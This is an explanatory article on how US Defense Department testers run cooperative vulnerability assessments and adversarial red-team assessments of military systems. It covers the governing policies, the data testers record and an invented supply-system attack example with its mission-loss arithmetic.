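# Cooperative and adversarial assessments in Pentagon cyber testing

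## Who tests Pentagon systems, and under what rules

Before a new weapon or business system goes into full service with the US military, government testers examine its cyber defences in two phases. In the first, the cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment (CVPA), they work openly alongside typical operators and administrators to find flaws in the system. In the second, the adversarial assessment (AA), a team attacks the system as a real enemy would while a military unit uses it. This tests whether the unit can still do its job when someone exploits the flaws.

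Cooperative and adversarial assessments of the same system can reach different results. A system with dozens of flaws may suffer little harm to its mission if its defenders catch intruders quickly, while a system with one serious flaw may fail its mission if nobody is monitoring it.

### Operational tests and who runs them

Cooperative and adversarial assessments are both part of operational testing, in which testers try out a system as the military will field it, with typical users, on realistic missions and against realistic threats. Developmental testing comes earlier, to find and fix faults while engineers are still building the system. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), an instruction that took effect on 9 December 2024, sets the current rules for operational tests. Testers must use the version of the system that will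 go to the field, or a close equivalent, and its trained operators must include cyber defenders where the system has them. The contractor's employees may take part only in the jobs they would hold once the system is in use.

Three organisations share responsibility for testing. One is the program office, which is responsible for developing and buying the system. Its manager has to find the money and time for testing, have the test resources ready 30 days before a formal event, and leave time in the schedule to correct faults before the next stage. The manager also charters the test-planning team, which includes testers, users, intelligence specialists and cyber experts.

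The operational test agency writes the detailed plan, runs the test and reports on it. Each military service has its own agency, independent of the program offices: the Army Test and Evaluation Command, the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force, the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center, and the Marine Corps Operational Test and Evaluation Activity. The Joint Interoperability Test Command does similar work across the services.

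The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, sits above them. DOT&E refers to both the director and the director's office, which Congress created in 1983, according to the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). For programs on its oversight list, DOT&E must approve the plan and resources for an operational test before the test can take place. Testers then need DOT&E's agreement to change the plan. If they lose or never gather required data, the test is incomplete unless DOT&E waives the requirement. Afterwards, the test agency and DOT&E each analyse the data, and DOT&E sends its own report to the Secretary of Defense's office, the official who decides the program's future and the defence committees of Congress. The report covers, among other things, whether the system is survivable, meaning that it can still support its mission under the threats in the test, including cyber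 threats.

The program office pays for the test but doesn't run or grade it. It can still limit the testing because it controls the budget and schedule. DOT&E can refuse to approve an inadequate test plan, but only for programs on its oversight list. The law puts the largest programs on that list, and the director can add others because of their cost, congressional interest or military importance. POGO reports that the list shrank from 251 programs to 152 in 2025, after DOT&E lost more than half its staff.

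The public has learned the results mainly from DOT&E's annual reports. On 30 July 2026, the office removed links to 25 years of these reports from its website, which the Pentagon described as a security measure. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross protested in a letter to the defense secretary, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). POGO found that the files were still online on 17 August and has posted copies.

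### Why an authority to operate does not replace a test

A Pentagon system also needs an authority to operate (ATO), which is official permission to run it. An official grants the ATO based largely on a review of the system's security controls, under a procedure called the Risk Management Framework. Controls are safeguards such as a separate account for each user, prompt software updates and regular backups.

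Some programs have treated that permission as proof that they need no further testing. Pentagon slides from NDIA (2021), a defence industry association, list excuses that the operational test agencies had heard, including that the program had done enough under the framework, already had an ATO, or had "inherited" its cybersecurity, presumably from the network that hosts it. The slides give no count of the programs that made these excuses, so it is unclear how common they were.

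The excuse is weak because of what a review of controls leaves out. Programs do not usually have to test their controls against a representative attacker, according to *Developmental Test and Evaluation and Cyberattack Resilient Systems* (2022), a set of slides from the Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC), a university consortium that works for the Pentagon. Programs also have not considered what defenders need to detect an attack and recover from it, according to the slides.

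DOT&E's *Procedures for Operational Test and Evaluation of Cybersecurity in Acquisition Programs* (2014), the memo that created the two phases, lists a control that requires staff to review audit records promptly for signs of improper activity. A reviewer can confirm that a written procedure exists and that someone is assigned to do the work, whereas testers in an adversarial assessment record how long the defenders take to notice each intrusion, if they notice it at all.

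DOT&E stated in the same memo that the requirement for operational cyber testing is independent of any requirement for "certification and accreditation", the older term for the authorisation process. Test planners also had to state whether the system would have its accreditation before the operational test and, if not, explain why. A program would therefore normally get its accreditation first and still have to go through the test.

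### How the two phases became the rule

DOT&E had a policy on testing "information assurance", as the Pentagon then called much of cybersecurity, from 1999. A forerunner of the present design appeared a few years later in military exercises. In its spending bill for fiscal year 2003, Congress told the military commands and services to run realistic evaluations of their network security during major exercises. DOT&E's *Information Assurance (IA) and Interoperability Evaluations During Combatant Command and Service Exercises*, from its report on fiscal year 2004, describes how the test agencies did this with three kinds of team. A Blue Team searched for vulnerabilities about six months before an exercise and reported them to the command. A Green Team helped the command understand and fix them. A Red Team attacked during the exercise.

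In fiscal 2004, six exercises went through the full sequence, and twelve had only the Blue and Green Teams. Every Blue and Red Team found vulnerabilities, most of them basic, such as open ports and missing or misconfigured intrusion detection systems. Where commands accepted the full sequence, DOT&E saw significant improvement between the Blue and Red Team events. This suggests that the sequence helped, but those commands had agreed to take part, and DOT&E attributed some of the improvement to the attention commanders gave the problem after agreeing. DOT&E extrapolated its figure for commands that did not take part.

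Exercises show how well a command defends the networks it already has. For systems that the Pentagon was still buying, DOT&E issued separate procedures in a January 2009 memo, followed by further memos in 2010 and 2013. It later called these together the "six-step" process. Some programs misread the 2009 memo to mean that cyber testing had to be done during initial operational testing, the main operational test before full production. J. Michael Gilmore, then DOT&E's director, corrected them in *Clarification of Procedures for Operational Test and Evaluation of Information Assurance* (2010). He wanted each system tested as early as possible once it was on its operational network, and the results sent to everyone concerned as soon as they were available. Testers could reuse the results of a penetration test less than a year old, even one by another organisation, if they had enough information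 to judge its quality and the threat it had imitated. The program's master test plan had to specify what the red team needed and which threat it would portray.

On 1 August 2014 Gilmore replaced the six steps with the two phases. His memo applied to every system on the oversight list that could send or receive digital information, even by USB stick. A system with a two-way data connection to an outside network, direct or indirect, had to go through both phases. For any other system on the list, the test agency proposed a level of testing and DOT&E decided case by case. Gilmore encouraged the agencies to follow the same procedures for systems off the list but did not require it. This gave some basis to another excuse in the NDIA slides, that a program outside DOT&E's oversight could ignore the memo.

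The 2014 memo also defined the system under test to include its hardware and software, the people who operate and maintain it, and their training and procedures. An administrator who has never learned to read an alert is therefore a weakness of the system, just as an unpatched server is. An adequate test had to yield enough data to identify "all significant vulnerabilities" in the operational environment and to show their effect on the mission. The first requirement is demanding because no search of limited length can prove that nothing remains to be found. The adversarial phase exists to meet the second, because a list of flaws does not show how they affect the mission.

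DOT&E's *Procedures for Operational Test and Evaluation of Cybersecurity in Acquisition Programs* (April 2018) revised the rules but kept the two phases. The memo replaced a 2014 memo of the same name and added procedures from several other documents, including the manual for certifying red teams. In a passage that Inside Defense quoted, DOT&E warned that it would consider adherence to the memo when judging whether the cyber part of any operational test was adequate.

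### The rules since December 2024

On 9 December 2024, the Pentagon cancelled the 2018 memo and moved its contents into a Department of Defense manual, *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024). The manual covers cyberattacks alongside physical weapons, electromagnetic attack, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. Testers still use both approaches, now called cooperative tests and adversarial tests. Programs repeat the cooperative tests for each acquisition decision. Whether they also repeat the adversarial tests depends on the "pathway", or set of rules, under which the Pentagon is buying the system. Major weapons, software and urgent purchases each follow a different pathway.

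In February 2025, DOT&E issued an interim guidebook with detailed advice on cyber testing. Joint guidance from the operational and developmental testers was to replace it.

A year later the developmental testers got their own manual, the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), which took effect on 25 February 2026. The Department of War is now another name for the Department of Defense, and official papers mix the two. The new manual is a "DoW Manual" on its cover but a "DoDM" in the official list, the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) uses both names in its opening pages. Rules that the department issued under the older name remain in force until cancelled.

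The 2026 manual covers every system in the department, on or off the oversight list, and allows cooperative and adversarial methods in the same event. It also requires programs to carry out developmental cyber testing before every decision on a system's authority to operate. The office in charge of developmental testing wants the results to inform both those decisions and the planning of operational cyber tests, according to the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering's *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace*. This should narrow the gap that the SERC slides identified, but it does not close it, because the manual expressly leaves the requirement for operational testing in place.

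However, the research and engineering side of the Pentagon issued the new manual, and DOT&E's role in it is to coordinate policy, so the manual is not the joint guidance. The two test offices were presenting cyber test policy together by June 2023, in a webinar whose slides come from CSIAC (2023), a Pentagon-funded cybersecurity information centre. Two years later, slides from CSIAC (2025) still listed an online guidebook for all cyber testing under the heading "Future".

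No joint guidance seems to have appeared since. As of 11 July 2026, the official list of manuals includes the December 2024 manual, with no changes, and the new developmental manual, but no joint cyber manual. The list alone proves little, because any joint guidance could be a guidebook, which might not appear on a list of manuals. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, does include guidebooks, and its entries from late 2023 to April 2026 show no joint cyber guidance either. But the log also omits the February 2026 developmental manual, so the absence of joint guidance from it is weak evidence.

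The interim guidebook of February 2025 was probably still DOT&E's working guidance in mid-2026, but more change is likely. In its March 2026 annual report, DOT&E promised to "reexamine and overhaul" test policy, guidance and manuals with its partners, and to reduce or even eliminate the traditional separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing.

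## The cooperative assessment

The rules for the cooperative assessment have changed several times, but its definition has stayed much the same. DOT&E's 2014 memo described an "overt and cooperative" examination in which testers look for every significant vulnerability and judge the risk that someone will exploit it. The *Cyber Survivability Test and Evaluation Handbook* (2025), from the Navy's test agency, OPTEVFOR, defines it as a cooperative evaluation of the system's vulnerabilities in an operational context. OPTEVFOR works from DOT&E's interim guidebook of February 2025, which now sets the data requirements. The cooperative assessment also serves as reconnaissance for the adversarial assessment.

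"Overt" means the people who run the system know about the test, and "cooperative" means they help with it. Navy testers get full access to the system, and the program office pays for its own experts to work with them. A real attacker might need months to learn how a ship's networks fit together, but the testers can ask the experts. The testers give up some realism to search more of the system in the time they have.

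The "operational context" separates this phase from a laboratory exercise. As in any operational test, testers need a near-final system and its real users. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2020) also calls for layers of defence at least one level beyond the system. But OPTEVFOR allows testers to do some or all of the work in a laboratory or at a test site on land if they can't do it on the real platform. This has tended to lengthen the adversarial assessment, because testers first have to confirm their laboratory findings on the real system.

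### From documents to break-ins

DOT&E does not set an order for the methods it lists, and testers can move back and forth between them. But the work naturally moves from reading to attacking, because each step helps testers decide where to look next.

The testers begin with documents from the program office, which should give them network diagrams, technical specifications, user manuals, training materials and earlier test results, including anything proprietary. DOT&E's *Cybersecurity OT&E*, a guide to writing master test plans under the 2018 memo, asks for diagrams of every connection between major subsystems and the protocol it uses. The diagrams should also show indirect connections, such as a maintenance laptop that technicians occasionally plug in, and physical access points such as USB ports.

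Testers use these diagrams to look for paths an attacker could follow. Some paths depend on a trust relationship, in which one machine accepts another's data or logins without checking them again. A scanner can miss such a path because it may involve no faulty software.

The 2020 guidebook includes one program's account of a tabletop exercise, in which staff talked through possible attacks before testing anything. They listed 22 suspected routes of attack, seven of them with a high impact on the mission. The list included routes that scanning tools could not identify. The program then planned a test on a cyber range, an isolated network for trying out attacks, to see whether the most serious attacks were technically possible.

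Interviews with operators and administrators can show where people run a system differently from how its documents say they should, for instance when a crew shares one login to save time. DOT&E counts people, training and procedures as part of the system, so a habit like this is a weakness of the system and belongs in the report.

Testers also inspect the equipment for things like exposed data ports and devices missing from the diagrams. The Navy's team normally visits about thirty days before the test to meet the operators, settle any concerns and find out where it can plug in.

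Testers next run automated scans, which compare the system's software and settings with lists of known flaws. Scans are quick but can disrupt the system. The Hill's *GAO audit reveals cyber vulnerabilities in US weapons systems* reports that scanning alone shut down some of the weapon systems reviewed by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. Testers therefore need to agree with the program's engineers on what they may scan and when. A system that shuts down when scanned also has a serious weakness, whatever the scan was looking for.

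Testers have to check which of the weaknesses reported by a scanner are real. A scanner may flag a program because of its version number, for example, when the vendor has already repaired the flaw without changing the number. In its 2026 manual on developmental testing, the Department of War tells testers to remove false positives, make manual checks and compare the results of several scanning tools. The same precautions make sense in a cooperative assessment.

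Finally, the testers try to break in with a penetration test, which shows how much access a weakness gives. An intruder might reach only one user's files, or might take over an administrator's account and move on to other machines. OPTEVFOR's team works through reconnaissance, scanning, exploitation and "post-exploitation", in which it extracts valuable information, keeps control of the machine for later use and tries to reach further networks. The program's experts help during the exploitation stage, which saves time in a search for weaknesses but would defeat the purpose of a simulated surprise attack.

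When the work ends, the test agency makes sure its tools are off the system. Its report should describe the configuration the testers found, which may differ from the diagrams, and cover every test event, including the failures.

### What the testers must record

The 2014 memo set a minimum list of data, including sixteen compliance measures based on a standard federal catalogue of security controls. The rest of the list covered the vulnerabilities found, the techniques testers used to exploit them, and password strength. The table groups the compliance measures by subject and gives the use of each.

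| Data | What testers check or record | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and privileges | Whether staff screen users before opening accounts, close unneeded accounts promptly and limit each user's access | Shows how much an attacker could gain from one stolen account |
| Identification | Whether the system identifies each user and device before granting access | Shows whether an outsider could connect unnoticed, and whether staff could trace an action to a person |
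| Password and token rules | Strength, lifetime and storage, and whether staff have changed default settings | Shows how easily an attacker could log in without exploiting a software flaw |
| Audit records and monitoring | Whether records give the time, source and outcome of malicious events, and whether staff review them promptly | Shows whether defenders would have evidence to work from |
| Configuration, updates and malware protection | Whether each installation matches an approved baseline and has current protection | Shows whether known flaws remain open |
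| Boundaries and communications | Physical protection of equipment and ports, control of data exchanges, and secure network connections | Shows where an attacker could enter or intercept data |
| Backups | Whether staff preserve copies of the data and have a plan for restoring the system | Shows whether recovery is possible at all |
| Vulnerabilities | Description, severity code, affected subsystems and implications for defence | Helps the program decide what to fix first |
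| Attack techniques | Technique, starting point, success or failure, time taken and difficulty | Shows how far an attacker could get from a given position |
| Passwords cracked | Number tried and number cracked, with the privilege level, difficulty and reason for weakness of each | Separates a bad policy from one user's carelessness |

The starting point of an attack can change what a result means. A technique that works only from an administrator's console matters mainly if an insider turns hostile or someone steals that administrator's login. Many more people could use a technique that works from an outside network. Failed attempts matter too, because without a record of them a reader can't tell which routes withstood an attack and which were never tested.

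Even a low rate of cracked passwords can be serious. If testers crack three passwords out of 200, or 1.5 percent, one of the three may belong to an administrator who controls the whole system. The repair depends on why each password was weak. Changing how staff install the system addresses default passwords, while a stricter password rule addresses simple ones that users chose.

The 2014 list no longer applies in its original form, because testers now take their data requirements from an appendix to the 2025 guidebook.

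### Why defenders hold back

The cooperative assessment also includes the defenders' tools and staff, because they are part of the environment in which the system will operate. When defenders detect the testers, they record what they saw and how they would have responded, but they do not act on it. If they blocked the testers' connection or shut down the account in use, the search would end at the first flaw that set off an alarm, and the testers would learn little about any weaknesses behind it.

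Cooperative tests also help defenders, because testers can tell them exactly when and how an attack took place, and defenders can then check whether their sensors detected it. The Department of Defense makes this argument for including defenders in cooperative tests during development. In a surprise attack, defenders must first work out whether they are seeing an attack, a maintenance problem or a harmless anomaly. When they are told about the attack, they can adjust their detection tools and gain experience in recognising an intrusion, even if they missed it at the time.

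But a record of intended responses is weak evidence of how defenders would perform. They know that testers are at work and will probably watch more closely than usual. They may also write that they would have disconnected a server when they don't know whether they could have gotten permission in time, or whether the mission could have continued without the server. The 2014 memo reflects this limit by requiring detection and reaction times only from the adversarial assessment.

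### More than a compliance review

A cooperative assessment can look like a compliance review because testers check many of the same controls, but they then attack the system. Program staff have sometimes responded to the results of an attack by citing the controls. *DOD Weapon System Cybersecurity* (Chitikila, 2019), a set of GAO slides, lists "pointing to controls" and "discounting results" among the challenges the Pentagon has to overcome.

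A system could pass every control check and still be open to attack. Suppose, for example, that technicians use a maintenance laptop to load flight routes into an aircraft's mission computer. The laptop has current updates and malware protection, and each technician has a separate login. The mission computer accepts data only from authenticated laptops, through a port behind a locked panel. A reviewer checks both machines against the list of controls and passes them.

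The mission computer accepts route files from the laptop without checking whether anyone has altered them. Technicians' jobs require permission to edit routes, so anyone who steals a technician's login can change a route, and the aircraft will load it. Each machine meets its requirements, but an attacker can exploit the connection between them.

A scan would find nothing, because neither machine has a known software flaw. The network diagram would show the laptop as an indirect connection, and an interview might reveal that nobody checks the files after they are edited. The testers could then log in as a technician, change a harmless value and see whether the mission computer accepts it. They would record that they started from the technician's account, and how much time and skill the attack required.

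OPTEVFOR defines a cyber deficiency as a weakness, or a chain of weaknesses, that would let an adversary affect the mission from a specific foothold. Here the foothold is the technician's account, and the whole path counts as one deficiency even though no single part of it would fail a review.

A stricter reviewer might have caught the problem. The 2014 measures require the system to monitor and control data exchanges at important internal boundaries, and checking the laptop's identity may not satisfy that requirement. But the rule doesn't specify how much checking is enough, and a reviewer has little reason to doubt the existing check until someone gets an altered file past it.

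The cooperative assessment could also miss the path if the planners treated the laptop as separate from the aircraft. The 2020 guidebook therefore tells test agencies to consider whether maintenance devices and mission loaders belong in the test.

### Commercial and developmental tests

Commercial penetration tests use much the same techniques. The payment-card industry's standard requires both a wide vulnerability assessment and a penetration test that tries to gain access, according to *Penetration testing*, guidance from Jisc, a British organisation that provides technology services to universities.

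The Pentagon's cooperative assessment differs from a commercial test in its scope and in who controls it. Under the payment-card standard, a company's own staff can do the testing if they are independent and suitably qualified. The Pentagon's rules assign the job to an operational test agency, and DOT&E supervises the programs on its oversight list. Testers also examine the system with its typical operators, in the setting where it will be used, and consider how each weakness could affect the mission. A commercial client could ask for all of this but doesn't have to.

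The Pentagon's approach is less strict about retesting than that of the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA). UKHSA's *Penetration testing* requires a test before a system's first release and at least once a year afterwards. OPTEVFOR has no annual rule and allows planners to skip a new test if the program has not corrected the known deficiencies, no change has opened a new attack path, and no new threat has appeared. The old verdict then stands, even if it was that the system is not survivable.

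Developmental tests can be hard to tell apart from the cooperative assessment, because the Department of Defense's developmental phase of "cooperative vulnerability identification" also includes scans and, when possible, penetration tests. But developmental engineers test a component, fix it and test it again, often long before the whole system exists, and their early tests need not involve a mission. The program's chief developmental tester leads this work, and the independent test agency takes over in the operational phase.

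A single event can serve as both a developmental test and the cooperative assessment if it takes place in a realistic operational environment and DOT&E approves it in advance. This avoids paying for the same scan twice, but it works less well when the developmental testing has been shallow. According to the 2021 Pentagon slides from NDIA, developmental test contracts had come to focus on getting an authority to operate, with vulnerability scanning among the main activities. On a program like that, the cooperative assessment may be the first serious attempt to break into the system.

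### What the cooperative assessment leaves open

OPTEVFOR divides the ability to survive a cyberattack into preventing it, mitigating it, recovering from it and adapting to new threats. It uses the cooperative assessment to judge prevention only. Under the 2020 guidebook, test agencies should also plan to examine mitigation and recovery. Testers can confirm during a cooperative assessment that a backup exists and that a sensor raises an alarm, but they can't learn how quickly a crew would restore the system in the middle of a mission or whether anyone would act on the alarm.

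The testers could prove that the mission computer loads the altered flight route file. They could not show whether a defender would notice the stolen login, whether the pilot would spot the wrong route, or whether the aircraft would still complete its mission. DOT&E asked testers to consider the operational implications of each vulnerability, but at this stage they can only offer an informed judgement because they have not yet seen anyone try to carry out the mission under attack.

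This also weakens the 2014 memo's stated aim of finding "all significant vulnerabilities". Whether a vulnerability is significant depends largely on its mission effect, which testers have yet to measure. The severity codes help, but each one covers a single flaw, and several minor flaws may be serious in combination. Forty weaknesses form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. Most of these combinations would be useless to an attacker, and good testers can rule out many of them from the diagrams, but nobody could try them all.

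Some parts of a system may also get little or no testing. In its planning guide, DOT&E tells programs to identify attack tools that the test teams lack and would have to develop, such as tools for data connections that don't use internet protocols. OPTEVFOR advises planners to consider leaving out an application if testers have already examined the environment that hosts it and the application opens no new routes of attack. This is a sensible way to save effort, but planners have to decide that there are no new routes before anyone has searched for them. Testing also covers only the configuration that exists at the time, so it can't find flaws that a later software update adds.

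GAO concluded in 2018 that the Pentagon probably knew about only a fraction of its vulnerabilities, because of limits on testing. This is good evidence that the department as a whole had not found all its significant vulnerabilities, but weaker evidence about what a completed cooperative assessment misses, since one of GAO's reasons was that some programs had not been tested at all. The 2014 memo did not ask testers to estimate how much they had missed. A second team could give some indication by searching the same system independently. If each team found many flaws that the other had missed, there would probably be more that neither had found.

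Later descriptions of the phase are more modest. The 2020 guidebook describes an examination "to identify vulnerabilities", without the word "all", and OPTEVFOR's testers try to find those that affect the mission. The 2014 wording makes more sense as an instruction to keep searching after finding one way in, even though a real attacker might need only one, than as a promise to find every vulnerability.

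## The adversarial assessment

In the adversarial assessment, testers examine how much an attack would harm the mission, which they could not determine in the cooperative phase. A red team attacks during a mission, and the defenders act on what they see, whereas in the cooperative phase they only recorded it. In its 2014 memo, DOT&E defined the phase as a test of whether "a unit equipped with a system" can support its missions while withstanding realistic cyber threats.

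Virtually all systems are open to attack, so DOT&E told testers in its 2018 procedures to also assess how a system would perform after an enemy had shut part of it down, Federal News Network reported. Robert Behler, then DOT&E's director, said that testers could not test everything and that systems really needed to be resilient and able to recover.

According to the interim guidebook of February 2025, the program office helps to design the adversarial assessment, and "adversarial" describes only the focus of the test. The name can therefore mislead program offices. The program's engineers explain how the system supports the mission and which attacks would be too dangerous to try. Without their help, the red team might spend its time on a server that the mission doesn't depend on, or break something that the unit can't replace. In the Navy, program managers attend the planning reviews, but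 OPTEVFOR signs the test plan and runs the test.

### Choosing what to attack

OPTEVFOR starts planning at least nine months before a test, and sometimes more than a year ahead for a ship or a global network. The planner may know a lot about computer networks but nothing about the mission, so the officer in charge of the wider operational test has to explain how the unit does its job. Planners break each mission into tasks and link the tasks to performance measures. The cyber test uses the same mission questions as the rest of the operational test, so testers can describe the harm from an attack in the terms they already use to judge whether the system works.

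The planner then looks for critical components, those whose failure, slowdown or manipulation would harm the mission. OPTEVFOR prefers a first list that is too long to one that is too short. The planner goes through the list with the system's engineers and asks what would happen if each component stopped working or sent false data. The planner then traces the routes an attacker could take to reach each one. A test usually takes longer when there are more critical components. On a whole ship, planners choose among entire systems, because nobody could test every component.

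Planners can also draw on a tabletop exercise, which the Department of War's *The DoW Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026) likens to a wargame. The exercise produces expert opinion about attacks nobody has yet tried, which is enough to choose targets but not to judge a system. OPTEVFOR encourages these exercises and accepts that they can reduce later testing, but tells planners not to substitute one for a test.

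Planners write the test objectives from the attacker's point of view: get into the system, stay there, move towards a critical component and cause a particular effect. They leave the choice of techniques to the red team, which can then adapt to what it finds.

### Rules of engagement

The red team often works on equipment that the military needs the next day, so everyone has to agree beforehand on what the team may touch. OPTEVFOR uses two kinds of restriction. If a component is "off-limits", the red team may not scan it, log in to it or do anything else that could change its state. If it is "no effect/no strike", the red team may pass through it to reach something else but may not make it a target. The second restriction might apply to a router that several systems share.

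The program office, the owner of the ship or other test asset, or an official with technical authority over the system can declare a component off-limits. They must give their reasons in writing. The handbook lists four main reasons: disruption of real operations, injury or death, permanent damage to the system, and damage to its surroundings. A shortage of spare parts isn't a sufficient reason. Only the authority that made the declaration can withdraw it.

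This gives a program office a way to keep a weak component out of the test. Two rules limit the harm: the program must propose another way to evaluate the component, and the testers must report a limitation if the missing data affect their ability to reach a verdict. But the alternative may provide much weaker evidence than an attack would, and the officials who list valid reasons for leaving a component out are allowed to give others.

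### During the attack

The red team works from storyboards, which are attack plans that testers develop from the cooperative assessment's findings. Each storyboard portrays an attack by an insider, an outsider or a "nearsider". An outsider might come in through an external network, while insider and nearsider attacks typically need a trusted or semi-trusted person to turn hostile. OPTEVFOR's October 2025 handbook limited its own red team to on-site attacks until it had built and accredited the equipment for remote ones. Until then, OPTEVFOR has to bring in another certified team for remote attacks.

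Meanwhile the unit carries out a realistic mission, which can be military or a business task such as paying suppliers. DOT&E required the network to carry its expected traffic, which makes an intruder's activity much harder to spot than on a quiet network. DOT&E wanted the attack to take place alongside other operational testing, which also gives testers a record of how the unit performs when nobody is attacking it.

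The defenders may belong to several organisations. Local users and administrators are usually closest to the system. A higher command may have its own administrators, and an outside network-security organisation may monitor the connections from hundreds of miles away. All of them need to take part, because a warning is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. If the outside organisation sees an alert within five minutes but takes an hour to reach the unit by phone, the attacker has more than an hour, even though the sensors worked and the analysts were quick.

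The test agency therefore has to watch the users, the defenders and the red team. For each attack, observers record much the same details as in the cooperative assessment, along with the red team's aim. For each defensive action, they record who acted, what they did, how long it took and whether it succeeded. They also note how the defenders learned of the attack. An alert from an intrusion detection system and a user's complaint about a slow screen both count as detection, but the complaint comes only after the attack has affected the user.

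Testers have to compare the red team's log with the defenders' logs to work out how long detection took. The logs' clocks must be synchronized, and observers have to decide which alert belongs to which attack. Defenders may also block an ordinary user by mistake during the test, which isn't a successful defence and can harm the mission.

The attack is rarely a complete surprise, because OPTEVFOR's team visits the site beforehand and briefs the people there. Slow detection is therefore strong evidence of a problem, but fast detection is weaker evidence that the unit would do as well if it weren't expecting an attack.

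After the test, the program office is responsible for returning the system to a known good state, and OPTEVFOR wants the plan to include money and time for this work. A scoring board then checks whether the testers collected everything they needed and whether they departed from the plan. It normally does this within 30 days of the data upload for a single system, or 45 days for a ship.

### What the testers measure

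The 2014 DOT&E memo, which the 2025 guidebook has since replaced, set minimum data requirements for this phase too. The basic measures are simple to define, but people can easily misread them.

| Measure | What testers record | Common difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | Time from each intrusion, gain in privileges or exploit until a defender notices it | An attack that nobody notices has no detection time |
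| Time to respond | Time from detection until defenders contain the attack | A quick response can cut off a service that the mission needs |
| Removal of the attacker | Whether, and when, the red team loses all its access | Defenders may close one route and miss another |
| Recovery of function | Time from the loss of a capability until the unit has it back | A system may restart before its data are correct |
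| Mission effect | Fall in a measure of mission performance | One mission is a very small sample |

An average detection time leaves out attacks that defenders never detect. If a red team makes ten intrusions and the defenders detect four of them after an average of 20 minutes, testers could truthfully report an average detection time of 20 minutes, even though the defenders missed six intrusions. Testers need to report the share of attacks detected alongside the average detection time.

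The 2014 list covered removing the attacker only under the time to "mitigate" an intrusion, with containment and quarantine among the examples. But defenders can contain an attack without ending it. They might isolate an infected server within minutes while the red team still holds a working password for the rest of the network. Only the red team knows for certain whether it has lost access, so observers have to ask it after the defenders believe they have finished.

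Recovery also depends on who does the work. DOT&E wanted testers to assess whether typical operators could carry out the restoration procedures. A crew at sea with only written instructions might struggle to restore a server that the manufacturer's engineer can restore in ten minutes. The current Department of Defense manual covers recovery during and after the mission, including whether the unit can adapt to similar attacks in future.

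Official documents classify these measures differently. OPTEVFOR places detection and response under "mitigate", while the Department of Defense manual gives the ability to detect, identify and respond to a threat as an example of "prevent". Two reports on the same events could therefore contain different verdicts on prevention, though the recorded times are easier to compare.

DOT&E's planning guide described a mission effect as the loss of a critical operational capability. The loss can come from the attack or from the defenders' response, such as unplugging their own server. The 2014 memo called for quantifying the effect where possible, using measures that testers had already chosen for the rest of the operational test.

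### An invented example

In an invented example, a unit uses a supply system to fill orders during an eight-hour mission, from 08:00 to 16:00. The system normally handles 100 orders an hour, so the unit expects to complete 800.

At 09:00 the red team logs in with a clerk's stolen password, and nobody notices. At 10:00 it floods the database with requests, which cuts the system to 40 orders an hour. At 11:30 an administrator looks into complaints about delays and discovers the flood. It takes her until 12:00 to get permission to take the system offline. The defenders close the stolen account, check the data and bring the system back at 13:00.

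| Period | Hours | Orders per hour | Orders completed | Orders lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack takes effect | 2 | 100 | 200 | 0 |
| Under attack | 2 | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Offline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| After recovery | 3 | 100 | 300 | 0 |
| **Total** | **8** | | **580** | **220** |

The unit completed 580 of its 800 orders, a loss of 27.5 percent. It lost 120 orders during the attack and 100 during the response. The defenders took 90 minutes to detect the flood and another 30 to respond, and they never detected the original login. Recovery took three hours if the clock starts when the system slowed down, or one hour if it starts when the defenders shut the system off, so a report has to include the starting point.

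A cooperative assessment might have found the weak password and the missing limit on database requests, but its list of vulnerabilities would be the same however many orders the unit later lost. The list would also leave out the 90 minutes before anyone investigated, the half hour spent getting permission, and the shutdown that caused nearly half the loss. The program could fix both flaws without making the unit any faster at responding to the next attack.

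The times also help the unit decide what to improve. If the administrator had found the flood after 15 minutes and everything else had taken as long as before, the unit would have saved 75 of the 120 lost orders. Halving the time offline would have saved 50. Better monitoring would therefore help more than a faster restart in this case. The unit could not have identified either improvement from a list of flaws.

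Shutting the system down was better than doing nothing. If the defenders had not responded, the system would have continued at 40 orders an hour until 16:00 and the unit would have completed only 440 orders, 140 fewer than it did. The unit lost 100 orders while the system was offline, but the attack would have prevented 60 of those anyway. Dividing the lost orders between the attack and the response shows when they were lost, but to judge whether the defenders made the right choice, testers also need to compare the result with what would have happened without a response.

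The example doesn't account for spare capacity, which could let a system work through the backlog in the afternoon, so that many of the 220 orders would be late rather than lost. The count also treats all orders alike, though a late delivery of blood to a field hospital matters far more than a late delivery of printer paper. Testers would need to decide before the test whether to count all orders, only urgent ones, or hours of delay. Otherwise they could choose whichever figure made the system look best or worst.

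### White cards

A white card is a simulated event that stands in for part of an attack. Testers might use one to give the red team an administrator's login, or to tell operators to act as though a server had failed. According to DOT&E, testers may need a card when the system is too fragile, or too important to current operations, for the red team to attack. They may also need one when the red team has failed to get in but they still want to see how the unit would handle an intruder. DOT&E told testers to use the cards "only when necessary" and to record what each card contained and when they issued it.

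The information testers lose depends on which step the card replaces. If the red team gets a login from a card, testers don't learn whether an attacker could have obtained it, how long that would have taken or whether the attempt would have set off an alarm. They can still watch everything that follows. If the defenders learn of an intrusion from a card, testers can't measure how long detection would have taken, but they can still time the response. If testers use a card to declare a server down, they see how operators cope but have no evidence that an attack could bring it down or keep it down for the stated time.

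If the testers in the supply example had handed the administrator a card about the flood at 10:00, she would have started asking for permission 90 minutes earlier, and the unit would have lost 130 orders instead of 220. The report would have put the damage at about 16 percent and would not have shown that the unit was slow to notice attacks.

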